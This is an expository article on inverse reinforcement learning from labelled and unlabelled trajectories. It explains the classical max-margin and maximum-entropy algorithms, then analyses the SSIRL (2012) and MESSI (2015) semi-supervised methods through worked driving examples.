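# Inverse reinforcement learning from labelled and unlabelled observations

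## Inferring a reward when only some observations are labelled

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The goals are represented by a reward, a number that scores each situation the agent can be in. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three early algorithms for the inverse problem, and researchers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to predict taxi routes, fly remote-controlled helicopters and train language models.

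Driving shows why inferring a reward is useful. A competent driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps clear of the kerb and pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, but would struggle to put a number on how much each of these matters. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said that they could drive but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. Because good driving is easier to demonstrate than to specify, an instructor drives a few trips and an algorithm infers the weights.

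A few trips provide little evidence about the reward, though, and an expert's time is expensive, while recordings of other people driving are cheap. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case with a handful of trajectories from an expert and a large number from drivers whose quality nobody has assessed. Some of these may come from the same expert on another day, some from other experts or near-experts, some from people who want something different out of a drive, and some may be noise. The expert's trips are labelled observations because somebody vouches for them, and the others are unlabelled. Researchers disagree about how the unlabelled recordings can help, mostly because they disagree about what an unassessed drive is evidence of.

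### States, features and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the car is and what surrounds it), a set of actions (steer left, hold the lane), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward r(s) for each state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the inverse problem, everything except the reward is given.

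A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory ζ is a recorded sequence of the states an agent visits while following a policy, with or without its actions. A roadside camera, for example, records where a car went but not how the driver used the pedals. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reserves "demonstrations" for data with actions and "observations" for data without them. The method of Audiffren and colleagues requires only the states.

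Most of the classical work assumes that the reward is linear in features that somebody has chosen beforehand. Each state has a list of k feature values, φ(s). Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen: five for the car's lane, counting the strips off the road on either side, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The reward is then

r(s) = θ·φ(s)

where θ holds one weight per feature and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". Sum the features along a trajectory, with discounting if the problem calls for it, and the result is the trajectory's feature count, f(ζ). For an on-off feature such as "in the right lane", the undiscounted count is simply the number of time steps the car spent there. Averaging over all the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's own feature count, f(π).

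Because the reward is linear in the features, the total reward of a trajectory is θ·f(ζ), and the expected total reward of a policy is θ·f(π). Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are. A linear reward can represent any reward function if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then k, the number of weights to learn, becomes very large.

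### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

If a reward is the same in every state, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Such a reward fits the instructor's careful driving, but it fits reckless driving equally well. The simplest example sets all the weights to zero. More generally, a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. This reward ambiguity affects the whole field.

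Ruling out the constant reward still leaves other degenerate solutions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention one that merely restates the expert's behaviour, by rewarding the agent for the action the expert took in each state and giving no reward for the alternatives.

A subtler family comes from shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel except for a term for the starting state, which no policy can influence, so the optimal policy doesn't change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains that a shaped reward is harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place. But if the way actions lead to states changes, for example because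 of new tyres or an icy road, the additions may no longer cancel, and an agent that optimises the shaped reward can choose the wrong actions.

Fu and colleagues also distinguish this ambiguity from another, that many policies can account for the same demonstrations. Of the two classical algorithms described below, Abbeel and Ng's resolves neither ambiguity, but they prove that performance does not suffer. The other uses the principle of maximum entropy to choose a single policy.

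### Abbeel and Ng's max-margin loop

Write f(E) for the average feature count of the expert's trajectories. The algorithm works like this:

1. Pick some policy at random and compute its feature count.
2. Find the weights θ, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The margin is the largest t for which θ·f(E) ≥ θ·f(π) + t holds for each earlier policy π.
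3. If t has fallen to a chosen tolerance ε or below, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward θ·φ(s), which yields a new policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature count, by simulation if necessary, add the policy to the list and return to step 2.

Each round starts with a guessed reward, computes the optimal policy for it, and then looks for a reward that distinguishes the expert from that policy as well as the earlier ones. If the first guess sends the car onto the grass, the next θ can penalise the grass. Step 2 solves the same problem as a support vector machine, which separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. The expert's feature count is labelled +1, and the feature counts of all the policies so far are labelled −1. Unlabelled trajectories have feature counts too, so the earliest semi-supervised method adds those counts to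 the same problem.

Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature count is within ε of the expert's. Under the true weights θ, the difference in total reward is θ·(f(π) − f(E)). A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and θ has length at most 1, so the difference is at most ε. The argument uses only the length of θ, so this guarantee holds for every admissible reward, including the expert's.

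When the loop stops, it returns a list of policies. For any admissible reward, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert. A designer can look through the list and choose one. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature count within ε of f(E).

Abbeel and Ng also give an upper bound on the number of expert trajectories needed: 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With fifteen features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 19,000 trajectories. This is a worst case, and their experiments needed far less data. In the driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the resulting trajectory of 1,200 samples was the only training data for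 that style. After 30 rounds, with the final policies chosen by inspection, the program mimicked all five styles. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 60.4%, and both had almost no collisions.

The learned weights did not always reflect the demonstrator's preferences. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, collisions received a large positive weight. But collisions also received a small positive weight, 0.0094, for the "middle lane" style, in which the demonstrator ignored other cars and drove through them. A driver who is indifferent to collisions and one who slightly prefers them behave the same way in a crowded middle lane. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and that its guarantee depends only on matching feature counts.

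A second experiment used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried reward. The algorithm needed a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. When the experimenters specified beforehand which regions carried reward, but not how much, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations. Knowing which features matter can thus replace some demonstrations, so unlabelled data would be useful if it supplied that kind of knowledge.

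### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that matching feature counts leaves too much open. Real demonstrators make mistakes. No single optimal policy may match an imperfect driver's counts, so the learner has to mix several, and many different mixtures fit equally well. Their proposal was to consider probability distributions over whole trajectories and, out of all those that match the expert's feature counts, to take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

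P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Where chance plays a part in what follows an action, the formula also multiplies in the probabilities of the transitions. That version is an approximation, and it relies on chance having only a limited effect on how the agent behaves.

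Modelling whole trajectories changes the probabilities even in small examples. There may be three equally good routes from A to B, one that leaves A by its own road and two that share a road before they fork. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that spreads probability over the actions at each junction gives the first route a half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork.

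To learn θ, the algorithm maximises the probability of the expert's trajectories. The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights, turns out to be

f(E) − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

or in words, expert count minus model count. If the expert spends more time in the right lane than the current model predicts, the weight on the right lane goes up. If the model tailgates more than the expert does, the weight on tailgating goes down. At the maximum the two counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee carries over. With certain outcomes the problem has no false summits, and climbing the gradient leads to the best fit.

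The sum runs over every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by using two passes. The backward pass starts from the end of the trajectory and computes, for each state and action, the total exponentiated reward of all continuations. Dividing an action's total by its state's total gives the probability of that action. The forward pass starts from the first state and propagates probability step by step to get the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these visits by the state's features and summing over states gives the model count. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats both passes.

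The test was large for its time, with over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for a rival margin-based method and 72.4% for the fastest route. The improvement is statistically solid but not huge, since taxi drivers mostly take fast routes anyway.

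The constant reward is no longer a problem, because under the formula above it predicts that all trajectories are equally likely, which is true only of a driver who acts at random. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as choosing the most non-committal reward consistent with the data. Fu and colleagues claim only that it resolves the choice among policies. In their account, it does not resolve the ambiguity from shaping unless the designer restricts which rewards the learner may consider. Their reading is safer for flexible rewards such as neural networks. When the reward is built from a short list of state features, most shaped rewards cannot be expressed anyway.

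A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of actions, not the randomness in the environment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of the problem at the time.

### Adversarial imitation

Both classical algorithms repeatedly solve a planning problem, which is slow in large environments. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids this by training a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward, which is high where it classifies the learner's behaviour as the expert's. Training alternates between improving the learner and retraining the discriminator on the learner's new trajectories. If training succeeds, the learner matches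 the expert's occupancy measure, meaning it visits each state and action as often as the expert does, with discounting. On most of the harder simulated control tasks, the method reached at least 70% of the expert's performance without hand-designed features. But Fu and colleagues noticed that a discriminator that can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert outputs 0.5 everywhere, which again gives a constant reward. They therefore gave the discriminator D a fixed form that weighs a learned reward function against the learner's own action probabilities. The learner trains on log D − log(1 − D), where D estimates the probability that the expert acted, and the function inside D remains as the reward after training.

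### What a label can be

So far, a label has meant that an expert produced the observation. This is indirect evidence about reward because it doesn't score any state. To use it, the learner has to compare the expert's trajectory with all the others the expert could have taken.

A label can instead record that an episode succeeded, such as when a robot put the block in the bin, regardless of who controlled the robot or how skilfully. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) treats reward learning as distinguishing successful trajectories from failed ones.

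A reward value on a single state is an even more direct label. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) considers a learner that has scores for some states and many more unscored states from its own experience. If the reward is linear, each score gives an equation, θ·φ(s) = r, and k noiseless scores on states with linearly independent feature vectors would determine θ. Constant rewards and shaping don't make the reward ambiguous here, because the scores give its values directly.

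Finally, a person may watch two trajectories and say which is better. The usual model, called Bradley-Terry, gives the first trajectory probability σ(θ·(f(ζ₁) − f(ζ₂))) of being preferred, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A zero reward makes this probability one half for every pair, so consistent preferences rule it out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that preferences have become a core technique for training language models, since most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

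### Why this is not ordinary semi-supervised classification

Semi-supervised learning trains classifiers on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. Audiffren and colleagues have the same kind of data and borrow tools from the field, but they deny that their problem is an instance of it. In classification, the label is what the learner must predict, so revealing the missing labels would leave an ordinary supervised problem.

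Suppose someone labelled each recording in the archive of drives with the driver's identity and skill. The labels would show which trips experts made, but not how experts trade speed against safety. The learner would still have to infer the reward, though it would have more demonstrations to infer it from. "Non-expert" is also a poor category, since it groups together near-experts, drunk drivers, and excellent drivers who are late for a flight.

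The argument is strongest for "expert" labels. If the label is "successful", and success is an acceptable reward, then a perfect classifier of successes is the reward. If the labels are scores on states, the problem is close to ordinary regression. So the analogy with semi-supervised learning improves as the labels get closer to the reward.

### Identifiability and accuracy

A learned reward can be wrong because there is too little data or because the reward is not fully identifiable, and more data of the same kind fixes only the first problem. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward. Accuracy is how close the reward learned from the available data comes to the true one, or to one that serves equally well. Cao and colleagues similarly distinguish between estimating a policy from observed actions, which is a statistical task, and inferring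 a reward once the policy is known. They show that the second task has no unique answer even when the policy is known perfectly.

Even if the instructor drives for a thousand hours and the estimate of f(E) becomes practically exact, the shaped rewards all remain in the feasible reward set, the set of rewards consistent with what is known about the behaviour. Enough scores on states, by contrast, would identify the reward, but three noisy ones give a bad estimate. Unlabelled data might conceivably help with either the ambiguity or the estimation error, but evidence that it helps with one is not evidence about the other.

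Accuracy is awkward to measure, and Arora and Doshi (2018) compare the options in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The distance between the learned reward and the true one is misleading, because doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, changes the values but not the best behaviour. Counting the states in which the learned policy agrees with the expert's treats every disagreement alike, though a single wrong turn can do more harm than a hundred trivial differences. They settle on inverse learning error, which measures how much worse the optimal policy for the learned reward does than the expert's policy, judged by the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is mostly a measure for simulations. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits a similar loss, which is why their method could satisfy it with a reward that slightly favoured collisions.

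### What an unassessed drive might be evidence of

Some researchers group unlabelled trajectories or compare them for similarity, and expect drives that are in the same group, or close to each other, to deserve similar rewards. Others treat the unlabelled trajectories as a mixture of successes and failures in unknown proportion, and train a classifier that allows for the hidden successes. Where a few observations have scores, a reward model fitted to them can score the rest, and the learner then trains on those estimates. The most cautious approach is to use drives of unknown purpose only to learn how the environment behaves, for example what happens on this road when a car brakes or changes lanes, and to infer what the expert wants from the labelled drives alone.

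## Unlabelled trajectories as clusters: the max-margin method of 2012

The earliest method for combining labelled and unlabelled trajectories, introduced in *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning* (Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012), assumes that good and bad trajectories lie well apart in feature space, with few others in between. This cluster assumption is common in semi-supervised classification. Valko et al. expected it to hold in tasks where some ways of behaving are more natural than others. For instance, an archive of motorway drives may contain many patient trips and many aggressive ones, but few that mix the two.

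Such groups appear in real data. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) fitted mixtures of rewards to 140 unlabelled autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The mixture with four distinct rewards scored best on a standard criterion for choosing between statistical models. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north.

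If the drives form groups, a reward is suspect when its boundary between good and bad drives cuts through the middle of a dense group. Drives that are almost identical then fall on opposite sides, and a tiny change in the weights would move many of them across. A boundary through a sparse region avoids both problems. With one expert trajectory and a handful of other policies to compare it with, many rewards fit the labelled data equally well, so even a mild preference for sparse regions could matter a lot.

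The same preference had already worked in classification. In *Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*, Bennett and Demiriz tested it on ten data sets and reported results that were significantly better on three and significantly worse on none.

### The hat loss

Each round of Abbeel and Ng's loop solves a support vector machine problem in which the expert's feature count has the label +1 and the generated policies' counts have the label −1. θ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

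In practice, a support vector machine allows some violations but penalizes them. The expert's total reward, θ·f(E), should be at least 1, and the penalty for any shortfall is max(0, 1 − θ·f(E)). Each generated policy's total reward, θ·f(π), should be at most −1, and the penalty for any excess is max(0, 1 + θ·f(π)). In the version that Valko and colleagues use, the boundary between the two sides is where the total reward is zero.

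An unlabelled trajectory could belong on either side. Bennett and Demiriz dealt with this by computing both costs, one as if the point were positive and one as if it were negative, and charging the smaller. The result is the hat loss:

max(1 − |θ·f|, 0)

A drive with |θ·f| = 0.2 has a loss of 0.8. A drive with |θ·f| = 1.5 has zero loss because it is clearly on one side of the boundary, and which side doesn't affect the loss. Plotted against θ·f, the loss is a tent with its peak at zero, so minimising it pushes the boundary away from the unlabelled trajectories.

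A small example with two features, minutes in the right lane and minutes over the speed limit, shows how this affects the reward. The expert's counts are (3, 1) and the first generated policy's are (1, 3). The smallest weights that meet both requirements are θ = (0.5, −0.5), under which a minute of speeding cancels a minute in the right lane. Suppose there is also a tight group of unlabelled drives at (2, 2). Their total reward under these weights is 0, so each incurs the full loss of 1. Weights of (1.25, −0.75) raise their total to 1 and remove the loss, while still meeting both requirements. A minute in the right lane now makes up for 1.67 minutes of speeding. If the group is large enough to justify bigger weights, it changes the inferred trade-off even though nobody has judged those drives.

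Weights of (0.75, −1.25) would also remove the loss, by treating the group as bad, and they are no larger, so the example favours neither solution. If the drives were slightly more like the expert's, treating them as good would take smaller weights, and the method would return that solution.

The two solutions also show why the hat loss makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the objective halfway between two solutions is no higher than the average of its values at the two, so an algorithm can go downhill from any starting point and reach the best answer. Here the point halfway between (1.25, −0.75) and (0.75, −1.25) is (1, −1), where the group's total is 0 and the hat loss is at its maximum. Each solution is therefore a separate local minimum. Ten unlabelled trajectories can be sorted into good and bad in up to 1,024 ways, and forty in up to about a trillion.

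Valko and colleagues used SVMlight, an approximate solver that Chapelle, Sindhwani and Keerthi (2008) describe in *Optimization Techniques for Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines*. The solver trains on the labelled points alone, then marks a fixed share of the unlabelled points as positive, choosing those that score highest. It retrains, swaps the labels of a positive and a negative point whenever this lowers the objective function, and repeats until no swap helps. The unlabelled points start with very little weight, which the solver gradually increases to reduce the risk of settling early in a poor local minimum.

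The solver can still settle on a poor solution. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Chapelle and colleagues found that SVMlight misclassified 68.8% of the points, which is worse than guessing, while the best solution to the same optimization problem made no errors. This is a weakness of the solver more than of the cluster assumption. Bennett and Demiriz could already solve a version of the optimization problem exactly with about 50 unlabelled points, more than any of the 2012 experiments used, and *Optimization meets Machine Learning* (2023) later gave another exact algorithm.

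### The SSIRL algorithm

Valko and colleagues call their method SSIRL, for semi-supervised inverse reinforcement learning. It replaces one step of Abbeel and Ng's loop:

1. Compute the expert's feature count f(E) and the feature count f(u) of each unlabelled trajectory u. If several unlabelled trajectories come from the same performer, average them.
2. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature count.
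3. Find the θ that minimises max(0, 1 − θ·f(E)) + c₁‖θ‖² + Σ max(0, 1 + θ·f(π)) + c₂ Σ max(0, 1 − |θ·f(u)|). The first sum runs over the policies generated so far and the second over the unlabelled trajectories.
4. Rescale θ to length 1.
5. Compute the margin, which is the smallest value of θ·(f(E) − f(π)) over the generated policies. If it is at or below the tolerance ε, stop.
6. Otherwise run the planner to find the best policy for the reward θ·φ(s), add that policy to the list and return to step 3.

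The constant c₁ penalises large weights, and c₂ determines how much the unlabelled trajectories count. With c₂ = 0, the third step is an ordinary support vector machine. At the end, the learner mixes the generated policies as Abbeel and Ng do.

The unlabelled trajectories influence only θ. They cannot enter the final mixture because the mixture has to specify actions, and the policies that produced the trajectories are unknown. A recording of one trip shows where a driver went, but not what the driver would have done at a junction the trip never reached.

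The unlabelled trajectories cannot count towards the stopping rule either. One of the unlabelled drives might be the expert's own, from another day, with a feature count within ε of f(E). If it counted, the margin would be below the tolerance in the first round, and the loop would stop before the planner had produced any policy.

Valko and colleagues rescale θ to keep Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee, but that guarantee depends on more than the length of θ. In the original loop, θ is the direction with the widest margin, so if the margin is small there, it is small in every direction, and the learner is close to the expert under every admissible reward. SSIRL chooses its θ partly to avoid the unlabelled groups, so a small margin in that direction doesn't rule out a wide one in another.

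### The experiments on two grids

The first experiment used a 64 × 64 grid divided into 64 macrocells of 8 × 8 squares, with one feature per macrocell. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves did not go as intended. Valko and colleagues drew a random reward for the expert, which was zero in most macrocells, and another random reward for a non-expert. Half of the unlabelled trajectories were new simulations of the expert's policy, and the other half came from the best policy for the non-expert's reward.

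After ten rounds, SSIRL's mixture earned more of the true reward than the mixture from Abbeel and Ng's method. The scores, averaged over 10 simulations, all lay between 0.12 and 0.15, so the gain was at most 0.03, or a quarter of 0.12. The improvement levelled off at about six unlabelled trajectories. (The paper's text has "iterations" here, but the experiment varied the number of trajectories.) The scores of Abbeel and Ng's method, which uses no unlabelled data, also varied slightly between settings because each setting used a fresh set of 10 simulations. This variation gives an idea of the noise.

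Valko and colleagues built the two groups into this experiment, so it shows how SSIRL performs when the cluster assumption holds. The experiment also gives SSIRL several extra samples of the expert's policy. One demonstration is a noisy sample of the expert's average behaviour, and Valko and colleagues say that the set-up tests whether unlabelled data can correct for this noise. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more expert data, even though it is unlabelled. It is hard to tell how much, because they did not compare SSIRL with a learner that averaged in the unlabelled trajectories closest to the expert's.

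The second experiment was meant to be more natural. A traveller starts on the left of a grid, and two places of interest, A and B, are in the right-hand corners. A river with one bridge runs down the middle. The true reward is 0.01 for being at A, −0.005 for being in the river and zero elsewhere, including on the bridge. The expert demonstrates one trip to A, and half of the unlabelled trajectories are also trips from the start to A.

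The other half were distractors of two kinds, used in separate runs. One kind went from the start to B, crossing the bridge, which is useful to know about, but then heading for the wrong corner. After five rounds, SSIRL did better than the method without unlabelled data, and its lead usually grew with the number of unlabelled trajectories. But all the scores lay between 0.00478 and 0.00496, so the gain was less than 4%.

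In the other version, the distractors went from A back to the start, and the scores lay between 0.00515 and 0.0056, so the gain was below 9%. These distractors are an odd test of clustering because a route and its exact reverse pass through the same macrocells, so only discounting makes their feature counts differ. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the first grid, a square reached after 63 steps counts about half as much as the starting square.

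Valko and colleagues also followed a single run on the first grid, with 10 unlabelled trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's method matched the expert's feature counts within a few rounds. Early on, SSIRL found a mixture that earned more than the expert's demonstration, but its performance fell after the fifth round.

### Why the groups do not survive the loop

The algorithm needs the unlabelled trajectories to form groups, each wholly good or wholly bad. The storks form groups, but not good and bad ones. In the terms of Zhu and colleagues, a bird that stays in the north has a different reward and is not a failed migrant. They also point out that people with the same preferences may take different paths, as when one shopper walks straight to a shop and another, heading for the same shop, keeps wandering into side corridors. Their model therefore estimates randomness separately from reward. SSIRL does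 not, so it could put an erratic drive by someone who shares the expert's goals in the wrong group.

Ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, raises a similar difficulty. In *Learning in Robotic Arm Simulator*, Valko proposed it as a student project on learning from unassessed demonstrations, and noted that there are several ways to succeed and that some attempts fail. A near miss may follow almost the same path as a success. The two separate cleanly if a feature records where the ball ended up, but may not if the features describe only the arm's movement.

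Recent work on clustering trajectories mostly no longer divides them into good and bad. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first group unlabelled trajectories by how they unfold and then learn a separate reward for each group. They avoid clustering methods that depend on clear gaps between groups, because such gaps are often missing when behaviour varies continuously, as driving styles probably do. Valko and colleagues acknowledged that unlabelled trajectories might not help at all if their feature counts did not cluster.

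A more damaging objection, which applies even when the groups are perfect, is that SSIRL labels every policy it generates as bad, however good the policy becomes. Audiffren and colleagues, who included all three inventors of SSIRL, raised it in the 2015 paper that introduced the method's successor, MESSI. The label is useful early on. If the patient drivers in the archive happened to drive mostly at night, θ might reward darkness, and the planner would return a policy that seeks out the dark. Labelling that policy −1 helps correct the mistake in the next round.

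But the loop is meant to produce policies that resemble the expert's. As it succeeds, the new policies fall within the group of good trajectories but are still labelled −1. A boundary that separates them from the expert must then run through that group, which the hat loss penalises. These labels are harmless in the original loop, where a vanishing margin only means that the learner has matched the expert. In SSIRL, however, they contradict the assumption that made the unlabelled data informative.

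The solver may have made matters worse. By default, *SVMlight* (Joachims, 1999) marks the same proportion of unlabelled points as positive as it finds among the labelled points. In the first round there is one expert and one generated policy, so the share is a half, which is correct for these experiments. By the tenth round there are ten generated policies, so the share has dropped to about a tenth. The solver would then mark about a tenth of the unlabelled trajectories as good, although half of them came from the expert's policy. Valko and colleagues do not say which share they used, so this is only a guess at part of the reason for the late decline.

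Their own explanation is simpler. Every round adds a generated policy to the sum in the third step, while the number of unlabelled trajectories stays the same. The generated policies eventually outweigh the unlabelled trajectories, and SSIRL converges to the method without unlabelled data. The benefit is therefore temporary, and the result depends on when the loop stops.

The stopping rule can't identify the best round at which to stop, because it measures closeness to the expert, and the best mixture in the single run outperformed the expert. Valko and colleagues could tell that performance peaked at the fifth round only because they knew the true reward. On a poster about the work, *Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), they listed the need for a stopping criterion among the method's disadvantages. Audiffren and colleagues doubted that anyone could design a good criterion,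 called SSIRL a proof of concept rather than an actual algorithm, and left the method out of their experiments.

Valko and colleagues defended SSIRL in 2012 by arguing that it needs fewer calls to the planner. Planning takes the most computation, since each call on their grid solves a problem with 4,096 states, while the support vector machine only has to separate a few dozen points. If unlabelled trajectories point θ in roughly the right direction from the start, the planner produces a good policy sooner, and it doesn't matter much that the two methods agree in the end. The averaged results fit this defence, since SSIRL was ahead when both methods had made the same number of calls, whether five or ten.

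The saving is least certain when the learner must match the expert closely, which is also when it would be most useful. Abbeel and Ng's upper bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε more than quadruples the bound. A learner with a small tolerance may need many rounds, and by then the unlabelled trajectories have lost their influence. The defence suits a designer who can make only a few calls to the planner and will accept whatever policy they produce.

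## Similar trajectories, similar rewards: the maximum-entropy method of 2015

SSIRL needs the unlabelled trajectories to form good and bad groups, but its loop breaks up these groups by labelling every new policy as bad. Audiffren and colleagues designed its successor, MESSI (maximum-entropy semi-supervised inverse reinforcement learning), to work without groups. They assume only that similar trajectories earn similar rewards.

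Under this smoothness assumption, if two drives keep to the same lanes, at the same speeds and with the same gaps to other cars, a reward function that scores one at 90 and the other at 10 is probably wrong, regardless of who drove. The assumption makes sense even when driving styles vary continuously from careful to careless.

MESSI adds this assumption to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights θ that make the expert's trajectories most probable. That method never labels a policy as bad, so it avoids SSIRL's main problem. It also doesn't use negative examples. Audiffren and colleagues note that even if they knew a recording was not the expert's, they would not know how to use that fact in the maximum-entropy model.

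### The pairwise penalty

The designer first has to supply a function s(ζ, ζ′) that measures how similar two trajectories are. When there is no better idea, Audiffren and colleagues suggest a Gaussian kernel on the feature counts:

s(ζ, ζ′) = exp(−‖f(ζ) − f(ζ′)‖² / 2σ)

Identical counts give a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the counts move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. (Most authors square σ in this formula, but the paper does not.)

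Suppose there are n trajectories in all, labelled and unlabelled together. The penalty on a reward is

R(θ) = 1/(2n) · Σ s(ζ, ζ′) (θ·f(ζ) − θ·f(ζ′))²

where the sum runs over all pairs and takes each pair in both orders. The bracket is the difference between the total rewards of the two trajectories. A big difference costs a lot if the trajectories are similar and almost nothing if they are not. MESSI then chooses the θ that maximises

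Σ log P(ζ | θ) − λR(θ)

The sum covers only the expert's trajectories, and λ sets the weight of smoothness relative to fitting the expert. The unlabelled trajectories appear only in R.

The idea of combining maximum entropy with a penalty of this kind comes from *Semi-Supervised Learning via Generalized Maximum Entropy* (Erkan and Altun, 2010), which used it to build several semi-supervised classification methods. A maximum-entropy problem can be written in two equivalent forms, with probabilities as the unknowns in the first and the weights θ in the second. Erkan and Altun added their penalty to the first form, but Audiffren and colleagues added theirs to the second because the first would have required extra parameters, whose number grows with the square of the number of trajectories. MESSI therefore compares the rewards of similar trajectories rather than their probabilities.

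The penalty becomes easier to understand as a matrix. Imagine a graph in which every trajectory is a node and the similarities are the strengths of the links. Let S be the n × n matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of S. The matrix L = D − S is the graph Laplacian. If the rows of a matrix F are the feature counts, Fθ is the list of total rewards, and multiplying out the squares gives

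R(θ) = (1/n) (Fθ)ᵀL(Fθ) = θᵀMθ, with M = FᵀLF/n

M is a k × k matrix, with one row and one column for each feature, however many trajectories there are. It contains all the information MESSI uses from the unlabelled data.

M also determines which directions of θ the penalty shrinks. The penalty is strongest along the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which similar trajectories differ most. If the drives in the archive are much alike except that some keep left and others keep right, the penalty pulls the weights on the two sides towards each other. It has no effect along directions in which no two recorded trajectories differ. For instance, if nobody in the archive leaves the road, every drive has an off-road count of zero, and the off-road weight can take any value without changing the penalty.

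R is never negative, and any local minimum it has is also a global minimum. When actions have deterministic outcomes, any local maximum of the expert's log-likelihood is likewise global, so the same is true of the whole objective. SSIRL's hat loss, however, can have many local optima that are not global.

### An example with three trajectories

Suppose each drive lasts four minutes and has two features, minutes in the right lane and minutes in the left lane. The expert's count is E = (4, 0), and two unlabelled drives have counts A = (3, 1) and B = (0, 4). With σ = 1, the similarity of E and A is exp(−1), or about 0.37. B is far from both, and its similarity to A is only about 0.0001.

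| θ | Total rewards of E, A and B | Penalty R(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 4, 2, −4 | 0.492 |
| (−1, 1) | −4, −2, 4 | 0.492 |
| (1, 0) | 4, 3, 0 | 0.123 |
| (1, 1) | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

In this example the penalty simplifies to 0.123 · (θ₁ − θ₂)², so it depends only on how differently the reward treats the two lanes. A reward function with zero penalty gives every drive the same reward, so it can't separate good driving from bad. A reward function and its opposite also have the same penalty, because reversing the sign of θ leaves the squared difference unchanged. The second row has the same penalty as the first, although it ranks B highest. Only the expert's trajectory gives the learner a reason to reward drives differently and shows which ones should get the higher reward.

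As an example of how the two terms oppose each other, suppose the road allows exactly five drives, with counts (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4). Under θ = (1, 1), the maximum-entropy model gives the expert's drive a probability of one fifth. Under (1, −1), the probability is about 86%. Larger weights of the same kind bring it ever closer to 100%, so without a penalty the likelihood keeps rising and there is no best θ. With λ = 1 and a search that starts from zero, the weights settle at about (0.68, −0.68), and the expert's drive has a probability of about 75%.

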